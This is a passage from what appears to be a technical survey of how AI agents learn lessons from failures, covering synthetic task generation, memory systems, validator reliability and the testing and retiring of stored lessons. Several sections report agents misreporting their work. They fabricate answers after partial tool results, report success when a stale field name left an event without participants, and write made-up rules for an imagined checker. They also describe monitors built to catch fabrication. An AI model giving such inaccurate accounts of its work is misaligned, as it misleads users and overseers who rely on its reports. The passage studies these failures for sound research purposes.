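| Show where the correction is wrong | The professional name of an Oscars host born Caryn Elaine Johnson | Whoopi Goldberg |
| Change the one detail that matters | The professional name of the actor who played Marty McFly | Michael J. Fox |
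| Add distractions | The full name of the writer of "Manic Monday", with articles about other people called Prince | Prince Rogers Nelson |

The Whoopi Goldberg and Michael J. Fox questions are especially valuable because they show where the lesson doesn't apply. An agent that learned "always give the full legal name" would get both wrong. The original failure was also graded a little harshly, since "Michael J. Fox" is a reasonable answer to a question about which actor played a part.

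In Forge, a second model checks whether each new task is valid and still tests the intended weakness. It has the same tools as the model that wrote the task, such as a search index of Wikipedia. On four benchmarks, Forge accepted 234 of 270 proposed tasks. Eleven were lost because of badly formatted output, and the checking model rejected the other 25. Of those, 18 were invalid, mostly because of a wrong answer or incomplete evidence, and seven no longer tested the intended weakness.

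Yuan and Qian tested the system on eight benchmarks with a Qwen3.5 model, adding one component at a time.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 55.66 |
| Automatic prompt improvement | 64.17 |
| Plus new tasks based on random examples | 62.38 |
| Plus failure modes | 68.24 |
| Plus the four kinds of variation | 72.18 |

New tasks aimed at observed weaknesses raised the score, while those based on random examples lowered it slightly. The targeted tasks also raised scores when used with other methods, by 2 to 9 points in all nine comparisons using other prompt optimisers and by 4 to 8 points in all three using the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

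These results support using real failures to decide what to practise. They are weaker evidence about invented explanations, because Forge invents tasks and the agent makes real mistakes when it attempts them. The random tasks also started from real training examples, so the results do not compare grounded material with pure invention. The mechanism given for each failure mode is still a model's interpretation of a log, and that interpretation may be wrong.

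#### Warnings based on past runs

In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use past failures to criticise an agent's plan before it acts. They argue that without this guidance, attempts to foresee failures can become "overly speculative".

To collect the warnings, the researchers ran an agent three times on each question in a training set and kept the questions with both successes and failures. A model compared the runs and described the planning mistakes that separated the failures from the successes. The researchers then merged similar mistakes and removed narrow ones by hand, which left three general types: not checking every requirement, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially. PreFlect compares each new plan with this list and revises the plan if it finds a match. It can also make a new plan when the agent gets stuck.

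They tested the system with GPT-4.1 on the 165-question validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks that require web browsing and other tools.

| Version | All questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 46.06% | 19.23% |
| PreFlect without past mistakes | 50.30% | 23.08% |
| PreFlect without new plans during the task | 51.52% | 34.62% |
| Full PreFlect | 58.18% | 38.46% |

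Unguided criticism beat the basic agent by four points. Adding the list of past mistakes gained another eight points, or about 13 questions. On the hardest questions the difference was 15 points, but that is only four questions.

The experiment does not show that the list helped because it was true. Removing it also removed detailed examples from the prompt, and any sensible checklist might have helped. An equally long list of invented mistakes would have been a fairer comparison. PreFlect reported a critical error in 74% of the plans it reviewed, but the better scores do not show how many of those warnings were correct.

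### Collecting failures with real tools

Developers can also let failures arise while an agent works. In *ISE* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one model invents a user and a request, another plays the user, and an agent carries out the work in an isolated workspace on a live operating system. The files, commands and error messages are real, even though the request is made up.

One simulated user, a product manager, wanted an analysis of data from a code repository. The agent failed to fetch the repository, and GitHub then rejected the access token with a 401 error. The simulated user decided to continue without the remote data, so the agent wrote and ran a script locally. By contrast, PALADIN's scripted entry for an authentication error ends with a successful connection.

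Luo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 23,132 of these trajectories. On 114 tasks from ClawEval, a benchmark of work on a computer's operating system, its successes rose from 22 to 43 (19.3% to 37.7%). A model four times the size without this training scored 30.7%. The trained model scored 28.9% when the training requests came from only three of the ten subject areas, and 28.1% when the training data included only the user's first message and the agent's response to it.

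No version replaced the real responses with simulated ones, so the results do not show how much real execution contributed. Simia achieved gains with simulated conversations, so real execution may not account for the whole improvement.

ISE discards any run that the simulated user never marks as complete, and only about 46% of the original requests produced a usable run. The data therefore includes many failures that the agent got around but few that stopped it from finishing the task. The simulated user judges progress from the agent's replies, so a run could also pass because the agent wrongly reported success.

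#### How often agents report false success

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured this problem in RetryRealistic, a test environment with real files, databases and permission controls. They set up nine kinds of fault in 30 tasks and tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults. They compared each final answer with the known result. An answer counted as a fabrication if the agent stated something wrong or unsupported as fact, and as an honest failure if it reported a problem or gave no result.

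| Agent | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Agents fabricated answers most often when a tool returned part of the data without an error message. They did so in 38.3% of those runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission. One agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. In a separate experiment, Kaynar and colleagues changed only the tool's response, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated an answer 35.2% of the time after a partial result and 16.0% after a clear refusal.

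An instruction to report missing data honestly reduced overall fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not help with partial results. An agent cannot report a gap it has not noticed. If the same agent writes the failure record, it will probably write nothing or store the run as an example of success.

A developer who labelled every run with its planned fault would make the opposite mistake, recording errors that never happened even though the runs were real. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, the fault was supposed to remove or alter data but changed nothing.

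Labels for outcomes were also more reliable than labels for behaviour. Two models agreed only 67% of the time when they sorted 216 runs into categories such as "retry loop" or "fabrication", but 94% of the time when they compared the answers with the known results.

### When the test itself is wrong

A known result is useful only if it is correct. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a case from GRADUS, their system for creating customer service tasks, in which the agent correctly departed from an expected answer that was wrong.

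In GRADUS, a model writes a task and a reference solution for an existing software environment. An agent then attempts the task without seeing the solution. Ordinary code replays both sets of actions from the same starting state, compares the results, and checks them against the company's policies.

In this case, a customer wanted an airline to cancel all of their reservations except one. In the author model's design, one reservation was ineligible for cancellation because it included a flight that had already taken place. The agent first refused to cancel it because the date had passed. After receiving feedback to look up the flight's status, the agent found that the airline had cancelled the flight, so the policy allowed the customer to cancel the reservation. The agent then cancelled it, which contradicted the reference solution.

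A system that relied on the reference would have recorded the correct cancellation as an error. It might then have advised refusing whenever the date has passed, the mistake the agent had just corrected. The earlier refusal would have matched the reference on this point, even though it was a guess.

When the results disagree, GRADUS uses a model to diagnose whether the task or the agent's solution is at fault. The model can send either back for revision but cannot approve the task. In this case, it identified the problem with the flight's status. It also found that the reference depended on no replacement flight being available, although the customer could have accepted a different type of ticket or a connection. The system chose a reservation with a flight that had landed, clarified that the customer wanted a direct flight, and accepted the task in a later round.

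Repairing tasks in this way preserves difficult ones that a simple filter would lose. Medium-hard and hard tasks together made up 41% of those that GRADUS accepted in the first round, but 75% of those it recovered in the second round and 83% in the third. In a test on telecom support, a model trained without any of these checks scored 65%. Multiple attempts and feedback raised the score to 71%, and repairing faulty tasks raised it to 75%.

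Still, some tasks with wrong expected results passed the automatic checks. From the tasks that passed, Ping and colleagues chose 137 on which Claude Opus 4.5 matched the expected result in at most five of eight attempts. Two people reviewed them, and both considered the expected result correct for 25 of 32 airline tasks, all 26 retail tasks and 70 of 79 tasks for an in-car assistant. Choosing tasks that a strong agent often fails also tends to select tasks whose expected result is wrong.

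The issue tracker's test copy could mislead the developer in a similar way. If a new installation has a 10 MB limit but the company has raised its own limit to 100 MB, the tests would confirm a cause that does not exist in the system agents use. Comparing the two systems' settings would be an easy precaution.

### Using a language model as validator

Running every record is often too expensive, so developers may ask a language model to read each one and decide whether to admit it. The quality of what gets through depends on the validator and on the records it receives. If q is the share of incoming records that are sound, s is the validator's pass rate for sound records, and u is its pass rate for unsound ones, then:

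share of admitted records that are sound = sq ÷ [sq + u(1 − q)]

Suppose a validator passes 89% of sound records and 10% of unsound ones. These figures are assumed, but they are close to the results of the human audit of Choi and colleagues' validator. For every 1,000 records:

| Sound records received | Sound records admitted | Unsound records admitted | Share of admitted records that are sound |
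|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 534 | 40 | 93% |
| 200 | 178 | 80 | 69% |

The validator is equally good in both cases, but with the poorer input, almost a third of the records it admits are wrong. Starting from observed failures can help by increasing the share of sound records in its input.

#### Why shared beliefs matter

The calculation assumes that the validator is equally likely to catch any unsound record. This assumption is unrealistic if the validator makes the same errors as the model that invented the records. Suppose both models wrongly treat a new upload to the tracker as replacing the old file. The validator will then be as likely to accept a record based on that error as a true one.

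If 200 of the unsound records in the batch of 200 sound and 800 unsound records came from shared beliefs, the validator would pass 89% of those, or 178, and 10% of the other 600, or 60. It would also pass 178 of the sound records, so only 43% of the 416 records it admitted would be sound.

Adding more validators with the same beliefs cannot solve this. Each one would pass sound records and shared mistakes at the same rate, and remove most of the other unsound records. Since the batch began with 200 sound records and 200 shared mistakes, sound records could never make up more than 50% of those that pass.

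In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check answers to problems in mathematics, logic, general knowledge and other subjects. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. Checking answers from other families gave the largest improvement on average, and the improvement was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike.

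Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev, even when the researchers ran them at high effort. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models built on the same base architecture shared more mistakes.

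A second judge with different weaknesses could catch some of the first judge's mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. But a low overlap doesn't prove that the judges' errors are independent. If two judges each made mistakes on a random 10% of items, they would share only about 5% of the items that at least one got wrong.

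#### What independent evidence adds

The result of a run in the real tool does not depend on either model's beliefs. Suppose the developer tests the 416 admitted records this way, and the test passes 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones, regardless of which belief produced them. About 160 sound records and 12 unsound ones remain, so 93% are sound.

When Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor for their agents, they also found that checks based on evidence worked better. An early version asked a language model whether the agent had fabricated its final answer. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct, so the model barely distinguished wrong answers from correct ones.

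In the later version, code checks whether the main values in the answer appear in the tool outputs, and recalculates simple totals. A language model checks only whether the agent has answered the question. The agent can revise a rejected answer once. Together with supervision during the task, these checks raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the language model's final check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%, so the code accounted for much of the improvement.

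The monitor helped least when a tool had returned incomplete data. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and it did not fall at all without the language model's final check. The agent that reported revenue of $32,000 had added up its rows correctly, so repeating the sum would not have revealed the mistake. To find it, the monitor would have needed separate information, such as the file's total row count.

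## Checks on lessons already in use

A lesson can pass every check before it enters memory and still cause failures later. Suppose a developer has confirmed this lesson: "The issue tracker rejects files over 10 MB, so put large files in the file store and link to them." The lesson becomes harmful if the agent follows it in another tracker that has no limit, or if the company raises its limit to 100 MB. It can also distract the agent from a more useful lesson about the same task.

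### How a true record yields a harmful lesson

Models often drop a lesson's conditions when they shorten it. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems on short essays about fictional people. One character, Thorne, builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored version mentioned the automatons but not the threshold. In a harder test that spread each rule over several sentences, all four systems cut or altered important details, and using a stronger model inside them generally did not help. A rule about a tool could lose its conditions in the same way.

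A true result can also turn into misleading advice. One task in *Hippo* (2026) asked which of a user's code repositories had more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was "N/A". In an early version of the system, a model that could see this answer wrote a lesson advising agents to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, agents retrieved the lesson and returned "N/A", although the correct answers named repositories. They failed each task in all eight attempts. A later version produced a lesson with steps for sorting the repositories and checking their stars, and agents succeeded in all eight attempts at each task. The developers had also changed which runs the lessons came from, so the new wording may not explain the whole improvement.

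Lessons go out of date when tools change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In one case, the name of the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent could see the new name in the tool definition, but it copied "attendees" from its earlier call. The calendar accepted the call and stored an event without participants, and the agent reported success.

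The effect was large across six models. When the documentation did not explain what a value meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. In a related test, success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. The services were synthetic, but the agents' experience was their own and had been correct when they gained it.

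An agent can also follow a sound lesson and overlook a better one. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* describes a run in which an agent had to add all the user's friends and coworkers on Venmo. It followed a rule about searching the phone's contacts and missed another rule about reading every page of results. The search returned five of the six friends, and the agent never added the sixth.

### Tasks that agents fail only with memory

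*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* also measures how often lessons cause failures. The researchers found 355 cases, across five memory systems, in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful run of the same task, found where the two diverged and chose a cause.

| Cause | Failures | Share |
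|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | 20% |
| The agent applied a sound lesson outside its scope | 41 | 12% |
| The agent misused a sound lesson | 45 | 13% |
| The agent followed a sound lesson and missed a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to any lesson | 171 | 48% |

About 52% of the failures came from following a lesson, and in 114 of those 184 cases the lesson was sound. Checking that lessons were true before storing them would therefore have prevented fewer than half of these 184 failures.

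The 171 failures with no link to memory illustrate how an agent can solve a task three times and fail the fourth by chance. The other categories are also uncertain, because the judge relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may not be what determined their actions. Nobody reran the tasks without the suspected lesson to test whether it had caused the failure.

One of the wrong lessons came from ExpeL, the system that keeps a shared list of rules. The rule was that a task to look at an object under a desk lamp was complete once the lamp was on, whether the agent was holding the object or it was only nearby. Given a vase to look at, the agent switched on the lamp beside it and stopped, but the task required holding the vase. A run used to derive the rule contradicted it. In that run, the lamp had been on for several turns with a pencil beside it, and the task ended only when the agent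 picked the pencil up.

### Linking lessons to the runs behind them

The paper's remedy, WikiTrace, keeps that evidence available to the agent. Its memory has three linked layers: short lessons, a summary of why each run succeeded or failed, and the complete trajectories. A model writes at most three lessons per run and states when each one applies.

On a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. Its prompt includes instructions to open the run that produced a lesson if the lesson lacks a needed detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and to look again whenever an action fails. The agent can search the stored files but cannot change them.

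The researchers tested WikiTrace with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments, Minecraft crafting and everyday apps. They counted separately the tasks that memory fixed and the tasks it broke:

Gain = P(success with memory | the agent usually fails without it)

Regression = P(failure with memory | the agent usually succeeds without it)

"Usually" here means in at least two of three runs. As a baseline, they also ran the agent three more times without memory.

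| Memory | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% (rerun) |
| Lessons without links | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

Simply rerunning the agent broke 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved, so a count of broken tasks means little without this baseline. Gain was 27 percentage points above the rerun with lessons alone and 35 points above it with WikiTrace, which adds links. ExpeL and two other existing systems averaged 80.3–81.7, with Gain 7 to 14 points above the rerun.

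In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent with links opened the successful run, saw that the procedure worked and completed the task. The agent without links followed the mistaken lesson and failed.

The researchers attribute the improvement over unlinked lessons to the source runs, but only WikiTrace's prompt told the agent when to question a lesson. Even when the agent opened no source runs, WikiTrace outperformed the unlinked version by 0.6 to 12.4 points on the text-based tasks and reported using fewer lessons, so part of the benefit may come from the prompt making the agent more cautious. Giving the unlinked version a similar warning would help separate the two effects.

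The links were most useful after something had gone wrong. When the agent opened a run because of a failed action, a surprising result or a doubt about a lesson, it scored 10.4 points higher than the unlinked version, compared with 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. The agent chose when to look, so the two groups also differ in other ways.

On crafting and science tasks, lessons from failed runs alone led to better scores than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both was best. But without links, lessons from failed runs also broke the most tasks, 9.3% in crafting and 9.4% in science. Links reduced these figures to 7.1% and 8.9%.

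WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as unlinked lessons. It also places every lesson in the prompt, which would become impractical with a large memory. Results with a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, were similar but covered only crafting and science.

#### What a link can show for an invented failure

An invented failure has no run behind it, so an agent that follows the link should find nothing. That is useful if the system treats the missing run as a warning. But if a model fills the gap with a made-up trajectory, the danger is that the log and the lesson will agree even if both are wrong. A run in an environment simulator has a similar problem, because its log contains simulated responses that may be wrong. If a developer has tested the invented failure in a copy of the tool, the link should lead to those tests.

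Even when a lesson comes from a real run, the trajectory may not show what caused the failure. If an agent mistook a brief server outage for a size limit, reading the trajectory would not reveal the mistake.

### Lessons that fade or don't transfer

A lesson can also fail to help because the agent no longer finds it among newer ones. *BenchTrace* tests this by giving the agent a recorded run containing a particular failure, followed by up to nine runs without that type of failure. The agent then continues a new run from just before a similar failure would occur. The failure avoidance rate is the share of tests in which the agent avoids the mistake.

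The table shows results for Qwen3-32B on text adventure games when the test used the same run as the original lesson.

| Agent | Lesson from the latest run | Nine other runs since |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 23.3% | 8.3% |
| Reflexion | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| EvoTest | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| ReMem | 37.0% | 36.4% |

EvoTest, which rewrites its prompt after each run, lost most of its advantage, but ReMem, which reorganises its memories as it goes, did not. The agent without memory also did much worse in the second column, although it had no lesson to forget. The tests with more intervening runs were therefore probably harder, so forgetting can explain only part of the decline. The percentages in that column are consistent with groups of only 11 or 12 tests.

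Lessons transferred poorly from one game to another. The agent without memory averaged 23.9% of the available progress, and all six memory systems scored lower when given a single lesson from a different game. One of them, AutoSkill, avoided the target failure most often (46.2% of the time, compared with 26.7% without memory) but had the lowest score, 17.6%, so an agent can avoid an old mistake and still do worse overall. The gap in scores mostly disappeared as the agents saw more varied runs.

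Such lessons transfer badly. For example, after playing a detective game, an agent wrote that it should always go north from the chief's office and never enter the restaurant before checking the mayor's home. These directions are useless in another game. A better reflection on the same game was to examine new objects and avoid exits that had previously led to death.

The avoidance rates are approximate because they rely on fixed rules for detecting whether the agent had repeated a failure. Those rules were right in 81.8% of the cases where a person and a language model agreed on the answer.

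### Testing a lesson with and without it

The most direct way to measure a lesson's value is to run the same tasks with and without it, keeping everything else the same. Cloos and colleagues did this with the agents on the simulated island. They edited one agent's memory to remove every mention of how to make new blocks by throwing a rock. The agent then built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other goals did not change.

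A lesson's average effect can hide the harm it does on some tasks. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes a lesson that told agents to check that names in a note matched the user's contacts before requesting money. On average, it lowered the probability of success by 0.03, but its effect ranged from +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses to −0.67 on tasks involving a single app, where the check was unnecessary. A developer should therefore count the tasks a lesson causes agents to fail as well as those it helps them complete.

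The test should include tasks where the lesson does not apply. For the 10 MB limit, a developer could ask the agent to attach a 40 MB file, then an 8 MB file, then a 40 MB file in a tracker with no limit. Only the first task should end with a link. If the agent also uses a link in either of the others, the lesson needs a narrower scope. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested lessons on four groups of cases and found that narrowing the scope repaired some harmful lessons while keeping their useful content.

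Agents can fail a task by chance, so failures that appear with a lesson need checking before anyone attributes them to it. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), 87 of 947 tasks went worse when agents had a set of written instructions called a skill, but some of the differences came from unstable runs. Repeating the runs without the lesson shows how many tasks fail by chance.

Asking the agent which lessons helped is a poor substitute for testing them. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) included lessons from an agent's playbook at random and compared the results with and without them. For two of three models, the harmful lessons carried mostly "helpful" tags. On AppWorld, these lessons were instructions to submit an answer even when the task called for none. The model that wrote them had only the pass or fail result of each run, and it made up rules for an imagined checker.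 When it had access to which tests had failed, it wrote no such rules.

#### How many runs are needed

A small improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. For separate runs with and without a lesson, the approximate number needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the lesson. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a rise from 70% to 75%, a developer needs about 1,250 independent runs with the lesson and another 1,250 without it.

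Running each task both ways can reduce this number, because the test then depends only on tasks whose result changes. If a lesson fixes a share f of all tasks and breaks a share b, the number of tasks needed is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [f + b − (f − b)²] ÷ (f − b)²

In every row below, the lesson raises success by five points.

| Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | Tasks needed, each run both ways |
|---|---|---|
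| 5% | 0% | 150 |
| 10% | 5% | 460 |
| 15% | 10% | 780 |
| 22.5% | 17.5% | 1,250 |

The last row assumes that an agent's two results on a task are no more alike than its results on different tasks, so pairing saves nothing. For the first row, at the other extreme, *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates a more exact figure of 157 tasks. With 60 tasks, the test would detect the same improvement about 8% of the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that pairing typically reduced the required number by a factor of 2.15 in 40 comparisons of language models. The saving may be smaller for agents whose results vary a lot from run to run.

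Developers can also save runs by testing a lesson where it should matter most. If it raises success from 70% to 90% on uploads of large files, about 60 runs in each group are enough to detect the effect. When developers test many lessons, surprising results need a second test, because with a 5% false-alarm rate, about five out of 100 lessons with no effect will seem to have one.

### What to store beside a lesson

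Most lessons will never be tested with hundreds of runs. Labels can help a developer decide which lessons to trust, test or remove. The table shows labels for the lesson about the 10 MB limit.

| Label | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Where the failure came from | A model invented it, and a developer tested and corrected it |
| Evidence | Links to runs or tests | 9 MB files succeeded, and 12 MB files failed |
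| Scope | Where the lesson applies | Attachments in this company's tracker |
| Date | When somebody last confirmed it | 2 November 2026 |
| Trials against it | Attempts to do what it advises against, with their results | Three 12 MB uploads since then, all rejected |

The origin label should show whether a lesson came from a real run, a simulated run, or a story with no run behind it. If the scope has its own field, the conditions on the lesson are less likely to be lost when it is summarized. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also recommends recording whether later observations have replaced a memory, and which actions and later memories that memory influenced.

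But agents may ignore the labels. Xu and colleagues added version numbers to the tool descriptions and told agents that the service had changed, but success with outdated experience rose only from 46% to 50%. Placing an instruction to read the documentation next to the request raised success to 99% when the documentation contained the answer. When the documentation lacked the answer, success was 25% with the instruction and 23% without it.

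Checking the result worked better. When Xu and colleagues told agents to read back what the service had stored, success rose to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. The agents still made the old mistake before correcting it, and they used more than twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience. This works for a calendar entry, which the agent can change, but it comes too late for a payment sent to the wrong person.

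It is therefore safer for ordinary software to act on the labels. After a known tool update, the software could withhold a lesson until somebody retests it. Because many changes are not announced, it could also require a check of the result once a lesson is too old.

### Retiring a lesson

If a bad lesson has shaped later runs, a model can learn the same error from them even after the developer deletes the lesson. The developer therefore also has to find the runs in which the agent had the lesson in its prompt, and any lessons drawn from those runs.

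In the earlier example, a false 25 MB limit led to a second rule that recommended compressing large PDFs. The developer should set the second rule aside until uploads of uncompressed files show whether compression is needed.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this kind of repair. While the agent works, the system records which memories, claims and tool responses each step used. Once someone identifies a faulty memory, the system deletes it and traces what depended on it. It keeps steps that have other support, marks the rest as invalid, and reruns only those needed to correct the final answer. It quarantines unsupported memories so that the agent can't retrieve them but a developer can still inspect them.

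The team tested the method on 150 cases with planted memory errors.

| Method | Answers corrected | Corrected answers that failed again | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model chooses the repairs | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Tracing, with selected steps rerun | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Tracing, with nearly all steps rerun | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

The third column shows how often a corrected answer was wrong again when the agent repeated the request with the repaired memory. Rerunning more of the work made this less likely but cost about four times as much. Outdated memories were the hardest to repair, and 78.1% of their corrected answers were wrong again under the cheaper method.

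The experiment provides little evidence about removing inherited lessons. Of 143 memories that might have depended on a faulty one, the system classified 141 as having other support, and it quarantined none. Its check is lenient because one unaffected source is enough, even if it supports only part of the claim. The method also requires records made during the original run and cannot undo actions outside the agent's memory, such as sending a message.

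Letting a system delete and revise lessons may improve results even without such tracing. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a playbook that could revise, merge and delete entries with a version of ACE that only added them. Average success on AppWorld was 16.28% with the new system and 9.28% with the add-only version. The new system also learned from failures it had confirmed against correct answers, so deletion may not account for the gain.

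A developer can't remove a lesson from a model's weights by deleting a single entry. If the developer has kept a list of the training examples, they can return to an earlier version of the model and repeat the training without the faulty examples.

### Trying what a lesson forbids

A false prohibition can survive all these checks if nobody tries the forbidden action. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) contains an example from a game about combining gems. An agent had tried fusion only once, with jade and opal, and got worthless slag. A later prompt prohibited all fusion at the second or third tier, including combinations the agent had not tried.

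*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the difference between learned caution and a fixed ban with a simple model. If breaking a rule never earns a reward, the chance that the agent breaks it after n experiences is:

α ÷ (α + β + n)

Here α and β set the agent's initial tendency. If both are 1, the chance starts at 50% and falls to 1% after 98 experiences, but never reaches zero. The agent can therefore still occasionally discover that the rule is wrong, which it couldn't do under a fixed ban that prevents every violation.

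For rules about tools, developers can get the same benefit by scheduling trials in a test copy of the tool instead of leaving violations to chance in real work. Trials are especially useful after an update or when a rule often stops the agent from finishing tasks. If a forbidden action really works 80% of the time, three independent trials have a 99% chance of at least one success. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) uses a similar approach to build memory, trying alternative actions from a copy of the original state or after a reset.

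One successful 40 MB upload is enough to retire a rule that the tracker rejects every file over 25 MB, even if the rule has many upvotes. Testing a warning that uploads occasionally lose data takes many more trials, as well as a check that each stored file is complete.

If an action is too dangerous to try on the real system and no isolated copy exists, the prohibition should stay, labeled as untested.
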